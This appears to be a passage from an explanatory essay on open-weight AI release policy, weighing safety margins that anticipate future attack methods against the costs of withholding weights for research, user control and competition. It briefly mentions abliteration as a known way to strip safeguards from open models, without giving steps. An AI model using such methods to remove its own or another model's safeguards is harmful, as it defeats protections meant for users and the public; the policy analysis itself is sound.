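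Özcan and colleagues want developers to meet "evolving, state-of-the-art" standards for assessing risk, and they call for research on safeguards that can withstand new forms of misuse. They also expect that better ways of tracing models could one day allow more open access. But if a newer AI model makes an open model more dangerous than its tier allows, nobody can move the open model to a stricter tier. The original decision in a tiered system would therefore need a margin for later attackers, and their report doesn't specify one.

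The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary guide to complying with the EU's AI Act. Özcan and colleagues report that it advises developers of both open and closed models to adopt core safety measures before release. It encourages developers of open models to focus on safeguards before release, clear documentation and telling later users about the risks, because they can hardly monitor the models afterwards. It is unclear from their brief summary whether the code also requires developers to allow for later attack methods.

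Testers who follow all this advice could still reach different conclusions about the same model, because they would have to choose the helper, the threshold and the number of years themselves. Thinking Machines leaves similar questions open in its framework, including what evidence should justify moving to the next stage and how uncertainty should affect the decision. It says it will publish more detailed criteria later.

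### The case against wide margins

A wide margin limits safety research even when it prevents harm. Much of what researchers know about weak safeguards, including the discovery behind abliteration, came from studying open weights directly. Casper and colleagues add that DeepSeek's release of R1 made independent safety research possible on a model close to the frontier. Hosted access can replace some of this direct study, but the company that runs the servers decides who gets access and which experiments they may do, and it may have little interest in studies that make its product look bad.

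Withholding the weights would prevent users from adapting the model or running it privately. It would also leave more control over the technology with the few companies that can train such models. Casper and colleagues warn that some models could concentrate a great deal of power if their developers kept them closed.

Competition can make a safety margin ineffective. China has embraced open-weight models, and CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that researchers see this as helping to close its gap with the United States. If an American developer holds back a model while a Chinese company publishes an equally capable one, attackers can use that one instead, and the American developer loses users. This argument against holding back a model is much weaker when the model would be the first to offer some dangerous ability.

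A margin can also become an excuse to publish nothing, because someone who wants to block a release can always assume faster progress, just as a developer eager to publish can assume none. In the earlier example, assuming a gain of 8 points a year over five years would call for a margin of 40, so the developer would have to hold back any model scoring above 20. Tests can't rule out such a forecast. Zhang quotes the machine-learning researcher David Krueger's warning that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe.

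For these reasons, wide margins are easiest to justify where the possible harm is very large and other protections are weak, as with some biological threats. A developer could use a wide margin for those threats and a much narrower one for lesser harms, such as help with ordinary scams. It should also publish the threshold, the yearly gain and the number of years it assumed, so that other researchers can check the forecast when the next model that can help attackers is released.
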